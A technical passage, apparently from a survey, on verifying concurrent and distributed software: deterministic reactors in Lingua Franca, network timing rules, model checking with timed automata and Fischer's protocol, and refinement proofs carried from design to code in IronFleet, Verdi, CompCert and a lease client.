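*Reactors*, by Lohstroh, Íncer Romeo and colleagues, had already defined the model on paper. Some of the imprecise definitions that Rossel and colleagues found were in this version. It described the code in a reaction only as "executable code", without specifying its inputs or outputs. The Lean version defines that code as a function from the values a reaction reads to a list of changes. The earlier work had also glossed over the requirement that no two components share an identifier.

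The pen-and-paper model also treated every reaction as reading and writing all of its reactor's state. All reactions in a reactor therefore needed an order, with an exemption for those that only copied values between ports. In Lean, reactions declare the state variables they use, so the exemption is no longer necessary.

The machine-checked proofs also show which assumptions each result needs. The earlier work defined reactors as having no cycles, but only progress depends on this. Determinism holds without it, and without requiring reactors to be finite. Anyone extending the model can use Lean to see which proofs a change breaks. However, Rossel and colleagues do not link any of the loose definitions to a failure in a running program, so these definitions are weaker evidence that machine-checking improves reliability than the data-loss bug in DynamoDB.

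The proof leaves out physical actions, on the grounds that their tags are inputs and that what follows from an input is deterministic anyway. It also leaves out mutations, which are reactions that add or remove connections while the program runs. Mutations already exist as components in the Lean code, but the execution rules ignore them because including them would require substantial changes to the determinism proof. The rules also omit execution times, so the theorems don't establish whether a result arrives in time.

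The proof does not cover Lingua Franca's syntax or its compiler. For anyone running a Lingua Franca program, the most serious omission is the software that compiles and schedules it, because a bug there could reintroduce the races that the model excludes. Rossel and colleagues hope their semantics will serve as the basis for a verified compiler.

### Waiting for messages on a network

On one machine, the scheduler can see every event. When reactors run on several machines, a message with an earlier tag may still be on its way. Suppose that a machine has an event with the tag 100 ms, that other machines send their messages as soon as their own clocks reach the tag, that no message takes longer than 10 ms, and that no two clocks differ by more than 2 ms. Any message tagged 100 ms or earlier will then have arrived by the time the machine's own clock shows

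100 + 10 + 2 = 112 ms,

and the machine can safely handle the event.

In practice the sender also needs time to compute, and messages may take several hops. For the aircraft door, Lohstroh and colleagues add up the delays along each path and take the larger sum. If each reaction takes at most 1 ms, the direct path for "open" needs 14 ms for two reactions in the cockpit, one network hop and the clock error. The path through the relay needs 24 ms for one reaction in the cockpit, one in the relay, two hops and the clock error. The door should therefore wait until 124 ms. By then "disarm" has also arrived. Both messages have the same tag, and the door declares its reaction to "disarm" first, so it disarms before it opens.

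Paladino, Li and Lee (2026), in *Maxwait*, give the current form of this rule in Lingua Franca. A machine may advance to tag *t* as soon as either of two conditions holds:

- every input port has received a message with tag *t* or later;
- the local clock shows at least *t* + maxwait, where maxwait is a waiting time that the programmer sets.

The first condition is always safe if each connection delivers messages in order. The second is safe only if maxwait is at least as long as the worst apparent latency, the longest gap between a message's tag and its arrival. If a message arrives after maxwait has expired, the machine has already advanced past the message's tag. It can detect this from the tag, and then runs a fault handler the programmer wrote. Whether the handler runs depends on the network, so at that point the program is no longer deterministic.

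The Lean theorem does not cover execution across a network, so the guarantee there rests on the argument about delays rather than on a machine-checked proof. The theorem's execution state has a single tag for the whole program, and all reactions at one tag finish before any reaction at the next one starts. On a network, each machine advances its own tag. Rossel and colleagues describe it as an open problem to define execution so that steps can be reordered across a time step while the result stays deterministic.

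Waiting makes the system slower to respond, but designers can reduce the wait by letting machines work with older information. In the first example, the receiver may have to wait up to 12 ms beyond the tag. If the connection has a logical delay of 12 ms, a message sent at 100 ms arrives with the tag 112 ms, so the receiver never has to wait for it, but its information is always 12 ms old. With a logical delay of 5 ms, the information is 5 ms old and the wait is up to 7 ms. The age of the information and the maximum wait always add up to the 12 ms of apparent latency.

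*Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) proves a general version of this relation, the CAL theorem (consistency, availability and latency). Consistency is agreement between machines on shared information, and unavailability is the time a machine takes to respond. Under the better-known CAP theorem, a system whose network splits in two must give up either consistency or availability. The CAL theorem replaces the split with a measured latency, and CAP is the special case in which latency is unbounded. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (2023) applies the theorem to systems that must respond to sensors on time. The equations use only addition and the maximum, because delays add up along a path and the slowest path determines the wait.

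The right compromise depends on the application. Paladino and colleagues set the waiting time for the aircraft door to "forever", since a door that stays shut is better than one that opens with the slide armed. For a cash machine, they choose 30 ms. The machine uses a local estimate of the balance to decide on small withdrawals, while other reactors wait for every message and work out the true balance. As long as latency stays below 10 seconds, the cash machine never works with a true balance more than 20 seconds old.

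Their emergency-braking example is harder to get right. A lidar sends data every 50 ms and a radar every 100 ms. When the controller expects both, it waits up to 50 ms so that it can combine them, and when it expects only the lidar, it doesn't wait. But the brakes have a deadline of 50 ms, counted from the same tag. If a radar message goes missing, the wait uses up the whole deadline. The brake reactor then runs its missed-deadline handler instead of its normal braking code, so the handler would have to brake too.

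### Measurements on vehicle software

AUTOSAR is a consortium that sets software standards for the car industry. Its Adaptive Platform, intended for computationally demanding uses such as automated driving, doesn't fix the order in which components handle messages. Menard, Goens and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR*, tested the brake assistant that AUTOSAR provides as a demonstration. In its chain of five components, two bring in video frames, and the others find the lane, detect vehicles in it, and decide whether to brake. Each component wakes every 50 ms and reads an input buffer that holds one item. If a new item arrives before the component reads the old one, the old one is lost. The vehicle detector needs both a frame and the lane found in it, but it can combine a frame with the lane from a different one.

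Menard and colleagues counted lost and mismatched inputs in 20 experiments with 100,000 frames. The error rate averaged 5.60%, but ranged from 0.018% to 22.25%. It seemed to depend mainly on how the components' 50 ms cycles lined up, which depended on when each component had started. A long test of a single run can therefore be misleading, because restarting the same software could raise the error rate from about one in 5,500 frames to one in five.

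For the reactor version, the researchers kept the original computations and wrapped each component in a reactor. They allowed 5 ms for taking in a frame, 25 ms each for finding the lane and detecting vehicles, 5 ms for the braking decision and 5 ms for each message between components. They report that this version ran correctly and deterministically on the same boards. The drawback is that every frame takes the time allowed for the worst case, here about 75 ms from the frame's arrival to the braking decision. The original is not necessarily faster, since a frame could wait almost 50 ms at each component before being processed.

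The errors in this study are lost and mismatched data, and nobody measured missed braking. AUTOSAR never meant the demonstration for road use. The allowances are estimates rather than proved limits. The study does show that the nondeterminism was common and that the reactor version removed it with few changes to the code.

Larger systems are harder to convert by hand. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin et al., 2026) describes a tool that automates this for ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. The tool reads the source code, generates a matching Lingua Franca program, and runs the original functions, unchanged, in the order that this program sets. The researchers tested it on a synthetic benchmark that imitates a self-driving system with 24 components. In 20 one-minute runs under ordinary ROS 2, the order of some pairs of functions drifted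 by up to 100% between runs, while under Lingua Franca it did not drift.

The tool cannot convert ROS 2 programs in which several components publish on the same channel, because ROS 2 gives the receiver no control over the order of their messages. It also excludes functions that stop and wait for a reply, and systems whose structure changes while they run. Engineers must also choose the logical delays, and Teper and colleagues suggest using the longest or the average latency observed. Neither is a true upper limit, so a slower message can still arrive after the program has moved past the message's tag.

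### Deterministic but wrong, or late

A deterministic program can consistently do the wrong thing. If the programmer of the aircraft door declares the "open" reaction before the "disarm" reaction, the slide inflates whenever both commands have the same tag, even though the program is a proper reactor and both theorems hold. Ruling out this error requires a specification that covers the slide, and either a proof or a search over all inputs. Lohstroh and colleagues were working on automatically generating models for such a search from Lingua Franca programs. Designers can also leave the order of actor messages free and search through the possible orders, as they do with the actor language Timed Rebeca.

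Determinism does make this mistake much easier to find. One test with both commands at the same tag exposes it, and the test gives the same result every time on any machine. In the actor version, the same test might pass a thousand times. In *Reactors*, Lohstroh and colleagues cite a NASA investigation into whether software could have caused Toyota cars to accelerate unintentionally. The investigators found no such fault but could not rule one out. Several threads read and changed sensor values without protection, so the same inputs could lead to a vast number of behaviours.

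This benefit is limited because tags are part of the input. A test of the bank in which the deposit comes 1 ms before the withdrawal does not cover the case in which the deposit comes 1 ms after. A robot with many irregular sensors can receive its inputs in as many orders as the processes of an ordinary concurrent program can interleave. The reactor model removes the variation caused by the scheduler and, under the stated bounds, by the network, but testers still have to choose which input timings to try.

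A program can also produce the right output too late. Lingua Franca lets programmers attach a deadline to a reaction, and if the reaction has not started by then, a handler runs in its place. This detects a late start but does not prevent one, and a reaction that starts just before its deadline may still finish well after it. Lin, Jellum and colleagues (2024), in *PRETVM*, say that the language usually matches logical time to physical time on a best-effort basis, without hard guarantees.

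Their own system works out a schedule in advance, with a limit on how long each cycle can take. This requires the user to state the worst-case execution time of every reaction on the chosen hardware, and the program to consist of periodic tasks. The program cannot use actions, including the physical actions that let in unexpected events such as a button press.

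## Model checking: searching every run, including its timing

A deterministic program can still respond wrongly to certain input timings, and most concurrent programs are not deterministic. Model checking addresses both problems by using a tool to visit every state that a model of the program can reach and check whether any of them breaks a rule. Mathematical extensions of the method also handle events that can happen at any moment on a continuous clock.

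### How the search works

The simplest algorithm keeps a record of every state it has seen and a queue of states it has yet to explore. At first, both contain only the starting states. It then repeats three steps:

1. Take the oldest state from the queue.
2. Check whether the state violates the property. If so, stop and report the run that led there.
3. Work out every step the model can take from this state. Store each new state with a pointer to the one it came from, and add it to the queue.

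If the queue runs empty, no reachable state violates the property. The search takes older states first, so it covers every state one step from the start before any state two steps away, and so on. The first violation it finds therefore ends a shortest failing run, and the pointers record each step of that run.

The two processes that each add one to a record without a lock have 12 reachable states: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2 states at zero, one, two, three and four steps from the start. One of the two states at four steps breaks the rule that the record's final value must be 12. Following the pointers back from that state to the start recovers the run, which is read, read, write, write.

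A liveness property, which requires that some event eventually happens, needs a different search because no single state violates it. An endless run through finitely many states must revisit at least one of them, so the tool looks for a loop in which the required event never happens. It has to ignore loops in which the scheduler never runs a process that could always take a step, because real schedulers usually run such a process eventually.

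### State explosion

Every part added to a model multiplies the number of states. Ten processes that can each be in ten positions have ten billion combinations, and a 32-bit variable can multiply that by more than four billion. This growth, called state explosion, is the main practical limit on model checking.

One remedy uses symmetry. If two processes run the same code, a state in which only the first has read the record is equivalent to the same state with the two processes swapped. Storing one state from each such pair cuts the example's 12 states to 8. With *n* interchangeable processes, the saving can approach a factor of *n*!, the number of ways to rearrange them.

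Partial-order reduction, like the swap lemma for reactors, relies on the fact that some steps have the same effect in either order. If two processes each take ten steps on private data, they have 121 combinations of positions, but a tool that follows only one order visits 21. The tool can safely skip the other states only if the property being checked doesn't depend on them.

The modeller can also leave out detail, for example by replacing a message's contents with "valid" or "invalid". This often shrinks the search the most, but it can also remove the bug, as happened when an early model of the DynamoDB outage had each Enactor do all its work in one step.

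### Adding clocks

Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced timed automata in the early 1990s. A timed automaton has a finite set of locations with edges between them, and a set of clocks that all advance at the same rate. Three kinds of annotation control its timing:

- A guard on an edge states when the automaton may take it, such as *x* < 300.
- A reset on an edge sets a clock back to zero.
- An invariant on a location, such as *x* ≤ 300, limits how long the automaton may stay there.

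For example, an automaton can recognise a double click by resetting a clock *x* at the first press of a mouse button and checking that *x* < 300 milliseconds at the second.

A state consists of a location and the exact value of every clock, so there are infinitely many states. *Model Checking Real-Time Systems* (Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues, 2018) explains how to group the clock readings into finitely many *regions*. Guards compare clocks only with whole numbers, so a reading of 120.3 permits the same edges as 120.4. With several clocks, it also matters which will reach its next whole number first. Two sets of readings belong to the same region if they agree on the whole part of each clock, on which clocks show an exact whole number, and on the order of the fractional parts. Once a clock has passed the largest number that any guard or invariant compares it with, its exact value no longer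 matters.

Two clocks with largest numbers 1 and 2 have 28 regions. In general, *n* clocks with largest numbers *M*₁, …, *M*ₙ have at most

*n*! × 2ⁿ × (2*M*₁ + 2) × … × (2*M*ₙ + 2)

regions. For two clocks with limits of 300 and 100, that is 972,832. Regions therefore prove that a finite search is possible, but they are too numerous to be practical.

Tools use *zones* instead. A zone is the set of all clock readings that satisfy some limits on the clocks and on the differences between them, such as *x* ≤ 5 and 1 ≤ *x* − *y* ≤ 3. One zone can cover many regions. The tool can directly calculate the new zone that results from letting time pass, applying a guard or resetting a clock. A loop that keeps resetting *y* but never *x* could still produce new zones forever, because *x* − *y* keeps growing. To prevent this, the tool discards limits beyond the largest number that matters. Bouyer and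 colleagues warn that this rule can give wrong answers if guards compare the difference between two clocks, so such models need a more careful version.

### Fischer's protocol

A small protocol by Michael Fischer shows how correctness can depend on time alone. Lamport (1987), in *A Fast Mutual Exclusion Algorithm*, describes it as perhaps the simplest possible way to achieve mutual exclusion, which means that only one process at a time can be in its critical section, the part of its code that uses a shared resource. The processes share one variable, *x*, which is 0 when the resource is free. Process number *i* does the following:

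1. Wait until *x* is 0.
2. Write *i* to *x*, at most *a* time units after reading the 0.
3. Wait at least *b* time units.
4. Read *x* again. If it still holds *i*, enter the critical section. Otherwise, go back to step 1.
5. On leaving the critical section, set *x* to 0.

Dutertre (2003), in *Fischer's Mutual Exclusion Protocol*, gives the condition for safety as *a* < *b*. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the protocol can fail:

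| Time | Process 1 | Process 2 | *x* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reads 0 | reads 0 | 0 |
| 0 | writes 1 | | 1 |
| 1 | reads 1 and enters | | 1 |
| 2 | | writes 2 | 2 |
| 3 | still inside | reads 2 and enters | 2 |

A model checker can find this failure without trying individual times. Suppose that process 1 has written its number while process 2 has read the 0 but not yet written. Let *p* be the time since process 1 wrote and *q* the time since process 2 read. Process 2 must have read before process 1 wrote, so *p* ≤ *q*. It must also write within *a*, so *q* ≤ *a*. Process 1 can enter only if *p* ≥ *b*. All of this can be true at once only if

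*b* ≤ *p* ≤ *q* ≤ *a*.

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, this zone contains solutions such as *p* = *q* = 1, so the search continues and finds the failure. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the zone is empty and the search drops that branch. If *a* and *b* are equal, one solution remains, in which process 1 checks and then process 2 writes, both at the same instant. The wait must therefore be strictly longer than the time allowed for writing.

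The same reasoning works for any number of processes. When process *i* enters, *x* holds *i*, so no process has changed *x* since *i* wrote to it. Any process still about to write must have read *x* as 0 before *i* wrote, but its time limit *a* would have run out before *i* finished its wait of *b*, so no such process can exist. While *i* is inside, *x* is not 0, so no other process gets past step 1, and any process that has already written finds the wrong number at step 4. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, prove the protocol correct for *n* processes with an ordinary invariant, by treating the current time as another variable.

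They also describe a trap in timed models, where time can stop or approach a limit that it never passes. If an invariant requires a process to write by time 2 but the modeller forgot the edge for writing, the model has no states after time 2. A failure that would occur at time 3 is then unreachable, so the safety check passes.

Fischer's protocol also depends on the hardware having a limit on how long a memory access can take. Lamport points out that the wait must cover the slowest possible access, which takes longer when more processes compete for the memory. On some machines, access time has no upper limit. An operating system can also pause a process between its read and its write. Similarly, in the DynamoDB outage, nothing limited the time between an Enactor's age check and its write.

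### How hard timed checking is

According to Bouyer and colleagues, deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a given location is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can do it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and the problem is as hard as any that can be solved within such a memory limit. The known algorithms can take exponential time.

Fairly small extensions make the question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model. Examples are guards that add clocks together (such as *x* + *y* ≤ 5), edges that increase a clock by one, and clocks that can pause. Models in which speed or temperature follows its own equation are a larger extension, and generally need the methods for continuous motion described later.

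When an automaton's constants are unknown, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some choice of values lets it reach a given location. The question becomes decidable if each constant is used only as an upper limit or only as a lower limit, as *a* and *b* are in Fischer's protocol.

Refinement requires checking that an abstract timed automaton allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. This is also undecidable in general, even though reachability in each automaton is decidable. Any number of events can fit into one unit of continuous time, and their times can encode the whole memory of a computer. A general method for comparing timed automata would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. For finite runs, the comparison is decidable if the abstract automaton has only one clock.

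These results rule out an algorithm that works for every case, but tools such as UPPAAL have found timing faults in real products. Bouyer and colleagues mention a ten-year-old bug in a protocol used by the electronics company Bang & Olufsen. Model checking also showed that the clocks in a wireless sensor network from the Dutch company CHESS could eventually lose synchronization, even if their speeds were nearly identical.

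### Timed Rebeca and the train door

Timed Rebeca is a language for modelling actors that send each other time-stamped messages. In it, "delay(5)" represents computation that takes five time units, "after(2)" makes a message arrive two units later, and "deadline(10)" sets the latest time at which the receiver may start processing a message. *Timed Actors and Their Formal Verification* (Sirjani and Khamespanah, 2023) explains that Timed Rebeca counts time in whole units, so checking takes much less computation than with continuous clocks. The language's tool, Afra, checks for missed deadlines, deadlocks and overfull message queues, as well as rules that the user writes. Time stamps could grow forever, so Afra treats two states as the same if they differ only by a shift of all their times.

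Afra can also use a semantics in which each step handles one whole message and each actor keeps its own clock. This preserves the order of events and can greatly reduce the number of states. But one state may show one actor at time 5 and another at time 2, so a rule that compares their variables can be misleading.

Sirjani, Lee and Khamespanah (2020), in *Verification of Cyberphysical Systems*, translated small Lingua Franca programs into Timed Rebeca by hand. In one program, a controller tells a train door to lock and, at the same logical time, tells the train to move. The safety rule forbids the train to move with the door unlocked. If the model records only the states between logical times, it has two states, "stopped and unlocked" and "moving and locked", and the program passes. If the model also records the state after each reaction, it has ten states, and two of them break the rule,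 including one in which the train has handled its message and the door has not.

Lingua Franca's determinism guarantees only that both orders end with the same result, so it does not exclude such a state. Whether the state matters depends on the hardware. Many industrial controllers buffer their commands and send them to the motors only after all computation for the cycle has finished. The intermediate state then never reaches the motors, and the two-state model is accurate. If the door and the train have separate processors on a network, the train can physically start first, and the two-state model is wrong.

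Sirjani and colleagues then delayed "move" and "unlock" by 100 milliseconds. Afra found that the new version fails if the driver tells the train to go at time 0 and to stop at 50 milliseconds:

| Logical time (ms) | Message handled | Train | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lock | stopped | locked |
| 50 | stop | stopped | locked |
| 100 | move | moving | locked |
| 150 | unlock | moving | unlocked |

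The "stop" message overtakes the earlier "move". The failure cannot happen if the driver's commands are always more than 100 milliseconds apart, but the program does not enforce this. In a third version, a passenger who keeps pressing the "open" button reopens the door each time before it can lock, so the train can never leave.

The examples are tiny, and Afra cannot analyse the C or C++ inside real reactions. But the examples show that a checker can catch mistakes in a program whose scheduling is already deterministic. Sirjani, Khamespanah and Lee add in *Model Checking Software in Cyberphysical Systems* that these checks follow only logical time. The train may physically start before a slow lock has closed, even if "move" has a later time stamp than "lock".

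### Model checking at Amazon

AWS checks designs mainly for bad orders of events rather than for timing. Newcombe and colleagues explain that TLA+ can express a limit on response time, but AWS's disks, operating systems and networks do not guarantee one, so such a check would rest on unrealistic assumptions.

In one of their cases, a bug had passed several expert reviews and was found only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling the algorithm, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but the checker found another run in which the fixed version still failed, and a stronger fix then passed the check.

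Brooker and Desai report that many engineers nevertheless struggled with TLA+, which looks more like mathematics than a programming language. Since 2019, AWS has also developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages. According to P's *Case Studies*, the language began at Microsoft, where a team used it to build and check the USB 3.0 drivers for Windows 8.

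AWS used P when it redesigned its storage service S3 to make every read return the latest completed write. Until 2020, a program that read an object just after writing it could receive the old version. Fixing this required difficult changes to the protocols of the index that locates objects, and checking models of these protocols exposed several design bugs early in the work.

Models in P and TLA+ helped engineers on the Aurora database reduce a distributed commit, the step that makes a transaction permanent on several machines, from 2 network round trips to 1.5. The checks showed that the faster protocol kept its safety properties. The gain was in speed rather than reliability, which complicates the argument that model checking leads to fewer failures. If teams use the extra confidence to build faster and more delicate designs, their systems may fail about as often as before. Brooker and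 Desai describe the willingness to try such designs as a benefit and do not report failure rates.

### Larger systems and real code

A system that passes every check at one size may fail at a larger one. For example, a buffer with room for four messages passes with four senders that each send one message, but fails with five. Newcombe and colleagues say that one part of DynamoDB passed for an instance large enough to give "high confidence". Extending that confidence to larger systems is an engineering judgement, and only a proof for every size could replace it.

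A proof that covers any number of processes can still rest on an assumption that fails as the system grows. Fischer's protocol is correct for any number of processes as long as *a*, the longest time a memory access can take, stays below *b*. In an invented example, *b* is 2 and each process adds half a time unit to *a*. The protocol is then safe with two processes, where *a* is 1, but not with five, where *a* is 2.5.

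The model is also separate from the code. Newcombe and colleagues write that engineers usually ask how they know the code implements the verified design, and that the answer is "we do not know". They knew of no tool that could establish this for systems as large as Amazon's.

In 2023, AWS built a partial remedy called PObserve, which checks whether the P model allows the behaviour recorded in a running system's logs, from tests or from production. This can reveal code that no longer matches its design, as in the DynamoDB outage, but only where somebody has written a model. PObserve also checks only past runs, and only the events that the code logs. If an Enactor logged the start and end of its work but not its age check, the logs would not show how old that check was when the Enactor overwrote the newer plan.

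## Carrying a proof from the design to the running code

A proof can cover every run in advance, unlike log checking, which covers only runs that have already happened. An inductive invariant shows that the design is correct at any size, and a refinement proof shows that the code does only what the design allows.

### A lease, a fence and an invariant

A lease is a lock with a time limit. If the holder crashes, the lease expires and another process can take over. But a holder that is only slow can also lose its lease, and may keep working without noticing. In an example from Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager*, process A acquires a lock and then pauses, perhaps for garbage collection. The lock passes to process B, and A then resumes as if it still held the lock. A common safeguard is a fence, a counter that rises each time the lock gets a new owner. Each owner includes its number with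 its writes, and the store rejects writes with an old number.

In a minimal design, the store has a counter *F* and each client *c* has a number *m*(*c*). All of them start at 0, and there are two kinds of step:

- **Acquire:** *F* rises by one, and *m*(*c*) becomes the new value of *F*.
- **Write:** client *c* changes the stored data, which it may do only if *m*(*c*) = *F* and *m*(*c*) is not 0.

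This design has no clock, so a client can take the lock at any moment, even from a healthy owner. A safety proof for it also applies to stricter versions in which clients must wait for the lease to expire.

The fence works only if no two clients ever have the same number, apart from 0. This condition is true in every reachable state, but it is not inductive. Suppose *F* = 4, *m*(A) = 5 and *m*(B) = 0. The clients' numbers differ, so the condition holds. If B now acquires the lock, *F* becomes 5 and B receives 5, the number A already has. The system can never reach a state with *F* = 4 and *m*(A) = 5, but the condition does not rule it out.

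Adding a second condition, that *m*(*c*) ≤ *F* for every client, repairs this. A client that acquires the lock then receives *F* + 1, while every other client has at most *F*, so the new number is unique. No client's number exceeds the new counter, and writes change none of these numbers, so the two conditions together are inductive.

Sergey, in *Multi-Modal Verification of Distributed Systems in Lean*, gives the general definition. To prove a safety property with an inductive invariant *Inv*, one must show three things:

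- *Initiation:* every starting state satisfies *Inv*.
- *Consecution:* if *s* satisfies *Inv* and the system can step from *s* to *s*′, then *s*′ satisfies *Inv*.
- *Safety:* every state that satisfies *Inv* also satisfies the property.

Consecution concerns one step at a time, so the proof does not depend on how many clients there are or how long they run. The hard part is finding *Inv*. According to Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a blog post about proofs in TLA+, this is one reason almost everybody who uses the language checks models instead of writing proofs.

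Veil, a verification tool built inside Lean, helps with the search. When a condition is not inductive, Veil displays a state like the one with *F* = 4 and *m*(A) = 5, and the user adds a condition that excludes it. *Lessons from Building an Auto-Active Verifier in Lean* (Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protocol that elects a leader among nodes in a ring, where the property "there is at most one leader" needed three extra conditions. Veil can also run a model checker on the same description of the protocol, and a proof in Lean guarantees that the model checker and the automatic solver work on the same system.

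### What a refinement proof must show

In the design, acquiring the lock is a single step. In the code, the client sends a request, the store updates its record, and the client receives a reply. A refinement proof needs a mapping *f* that assigns a design state *f*(*s*) to every code state *s*. Here, *f* can take *F* from the store's record. For *m*(*c*), it can take the number in a reply on its way to *c*, or the number in *c*'s memory if there is no such reply. If A acquires the lock when the counter is at 4, the states correspond like this:

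| Code step | Store's record | Reply in transit | A's memory | Design state | Design step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4 | none | 0 | *F* = 4, *m*(A) = 0 | |
| A sends a request | 4 | none | 0 | *F* = 4, *m*(A) = 0 | none |
| Store updates and replies | 5 | 5 | 0 | *F* = 5, *m*(A) = 5 | Acquire |
| A receives the reply | 5 | none | 5 | *F* = 5, *m*(A) = 5 | none |

The mapping must meet three conditions:

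1. If *s* is a starting state of the code, *f*(*s*) is a starting state of the design.
2. If the code can step from a reachable state *s* to *s*′, the design can get from *f*(*s*) to *f*(*s*′) in zero or more steps.
3. Whatever the outside world can observe in *s*, such as the stored data, agrees with *f*(*s*).

Every run of the code then corresponds to a run of the design, so the design's safety properties hold for the code. Without the definition's condition on what can be observed from outside, one could "prove" any program correct by mapping every code state to the same starting state.

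Trying to write the proof can also expose gaps in the design. If the network loses A's reply, the mapped value of *m*(A) falls from 5 back to 0, and the design has no step that does this. The proof fails until the designer adds a step in which a client gives up its number. The invariant still holds with this step, since 0 is never greater than *F* and clients may share the number 0.

This form of refinement does not carry liveness properties over to the code. A program that never does anything meets all three conditions, so liveness needs a separate proof.

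### IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar

Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues used refinement in *IronFleet* (2015) to connect distributed protocols to executable code. They worked in Dafny, a language that hands most proof steps to an automatic solver. Each of their systems has three layers. A short specification describes the whole system as if it ran on one machine. A protocol describes many hosts exchanging messages that the network may delay, drop or duplicate. The code on each host handles practical details such as bounded integers and packets of bytes. One refinement proof connects the protocol to the specification, and another connects the code to the protocol.

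The team built two systems this way. IronRSL keeps copies of a service consistent, and IronKV spreads a table of keys and values over several hosts. IronKV's specification is 34 lines long and describes an ordinary hash table. IronKV's most important invariant is that exactly one host or message in transit claims each key. If the network could lose a message moving keys between hosts, those keys would vanish and the refinement proof would fail. The team therefore added a component that resends messages until the receiver acknowledges them.

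The project has 5,114 lines of executable code and 39,253 lines of proof, or 7.7 lines of proof for each line of code. Developing the method and both systems took about 3.7 person-years. Hawblitzel and colleagues report that both systems worked on the first run. IronKV was competitive in speed with Redis, a popular unverified store, while an unverified counterpart of IronRSL handled up to 2.4 times as many requests. Hawblitzel and colleagues also proved liveness, meaning that a client that keeps repeating a request to IronRSL eventually gets a reply, as long as enough servers keep running and messages between them eventually start arriving within some fixed delay.

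The proofs treat everything a host does in response to messages as one indivisible step, although many hosts work at once. To justify this, Hawblitzel and colleagues rearrange the events of a real run until each host's work forms an unbroken block, much as the swap lemma reorders reactions. This works if a host finishes receiving before it starts sending, and reads its clock at most once, between the two. Dafny checks that the code follows this rule, but the argument that the rule is enough was made only on paper, without a machine check.

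*Verdi*, by Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, took a different approach in the same year. The programmer first proves a system correct for an ideal network, then applies a *verified system transformer*, which adds protection against faults and comes with a proof that the original guarantees still hold. In the paper's lock server example, a client releases the lock and acquires it again, and then a second copy of its release message arrives. The server would free the lock while the client still held it. A transformer prevents this by numbering every message and discarding repeats. Its proof covers any system, so the lock server needs no new invariant.

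Verdi implements Raft as a 520-line transformer that turns a program for one machine into a replicated one. A 4,144-line proof shows that clients see one consistent order of operations, assuming that all servers apply the same commands in the same order. When Wilcox and colleagues presented the work, the proof of that assumption had reached 30,000 lines and was still incomplete. They finished it in August 2015. While writing proofs, they discovered that servers in their implementation could delete committed entries after a complex series of failures. However, this version of Raft leaves out membership changes, the feature in which Amos and Zhang found a fault.

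Programmers write Verdi systems in Rocq, which converts them to the language OCaml so they can run. In a test of only 100 requests, a verified key-value store handled 34.3 requests a second, while etcd, an established store that also uses Raft, handled 38.9.

*Chapar* (Lesani, Bell and Chlipala, 2016) extends verification to the programs that use a distributed store. Suppose Alice uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. On some stores, Bob can see the message before the photo has reached his copy. *Causal consistency* prevents this by making an update visible only when every update it depends on is visible too. *Chapar* defines an abstract semantics that contains every causally consistent run of a program. It proves that two store designs from the literature refine this semantics, and it provides a model checker that tests client programs against it. A program that passes this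 check is safe on either store, and a new store needs only its own refinement proof.

### From source code to machine code

A proof about source code does not rule out faults that the compiler introduces. Verdi relies on the OCaml compiler, and IronFleet relies on Dafny's compiler and Microsoft's .NET.

CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified in Rocq, closes this gap for sequential C. Its main theorem is another refinement result. If the source program has no undefined behaviour and the compiler produces assembly code, then the assembly code can do only what the C semantics allows. The assembly code may have fewer behaviours than the source. For example, C lets a compiler choose which function to call first in f() + g(), and the assembly code always uses the order that CompCert chose. The compiler works in many small passes, each with its own proof, and the theorem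 follows by chaining these proofs. Wilcox and colleagues modelled their system transformers on this method and cite studies that found CompCert more reliable than conventional compilers.

The theorem does not cover a program that, for example, reads past the end of an array. It also stops at assembly code, so the assembler and the linker, which produce the final file, must be correct too.

Vélus extends the chain upwards to Lustre, a language for controllers that run in regular cycles. Each variable in Lustre is an endless sequence with one value per cycle. Simplified slightly, a countdown for a lease could be

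remaining = 10 fby (if renewed then 10 else remaining − 1),

where "fby" means "followed by". The value is 10 in the first cycle and afterwards depends on the previous cycle. If a renewal arrives in the third cycle only, the sequence starts 10, 9, 8, 10, 9.

Vélus turns such equations into code that runs once per cycle, putting the calculations in a workable order and storing the values that the next cycle needs. Timothy Bourke and colleagues proved in Rocq that this translation preserves the meaning of the equations, and they connected the result to CompCert. Together, the proofs show that the assembly code reads inputs and writes outputs in the sequence the Lustre program defines. The theorem covers the order of cycles but not how long each one lasts. If a cycle should last one second but the processor takes two, the countdown still runs 10, 9, 8 and the theorem still holds, but the lease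 lasts twice as long as intended.

Another approach is to prove properties of the machine code itself, without relying on a verified compiler. Heiser (2025) describes proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, that connect an abstract model to the C code and the C code to the binary. He notes that they do not yet cover start-up code or running on several processor cores. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the unmodified machine code of Signal's messaging library. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Lean checks those lines, so a reader doesn't need to trust them, but does need to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves.

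### A lease client with nearly every link

In *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, Brooker (2026) applies most of these methods to one small program, a client for leases stored in either of two AWS databases, DynamoDB or Aurora DSQL. The work took him about three hours and an AI coding agent a day. He has not read any of the implementation, so his confidence in it rests on the specification and the checks.

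The specification has four parts: the properties that must hold, the assumptions, a description of the protocol, and a semantics for the two databases. Three of the properties are:

- **P1:** at most one client holds a lease that it judges to be valid.
- **P2:** a later owner always has a higher fence number than an earlier one, and the store's number never decreases.
- **P3:** if a fenced write succeeds, it came from the session that the store listed as the owner when the write took effect.

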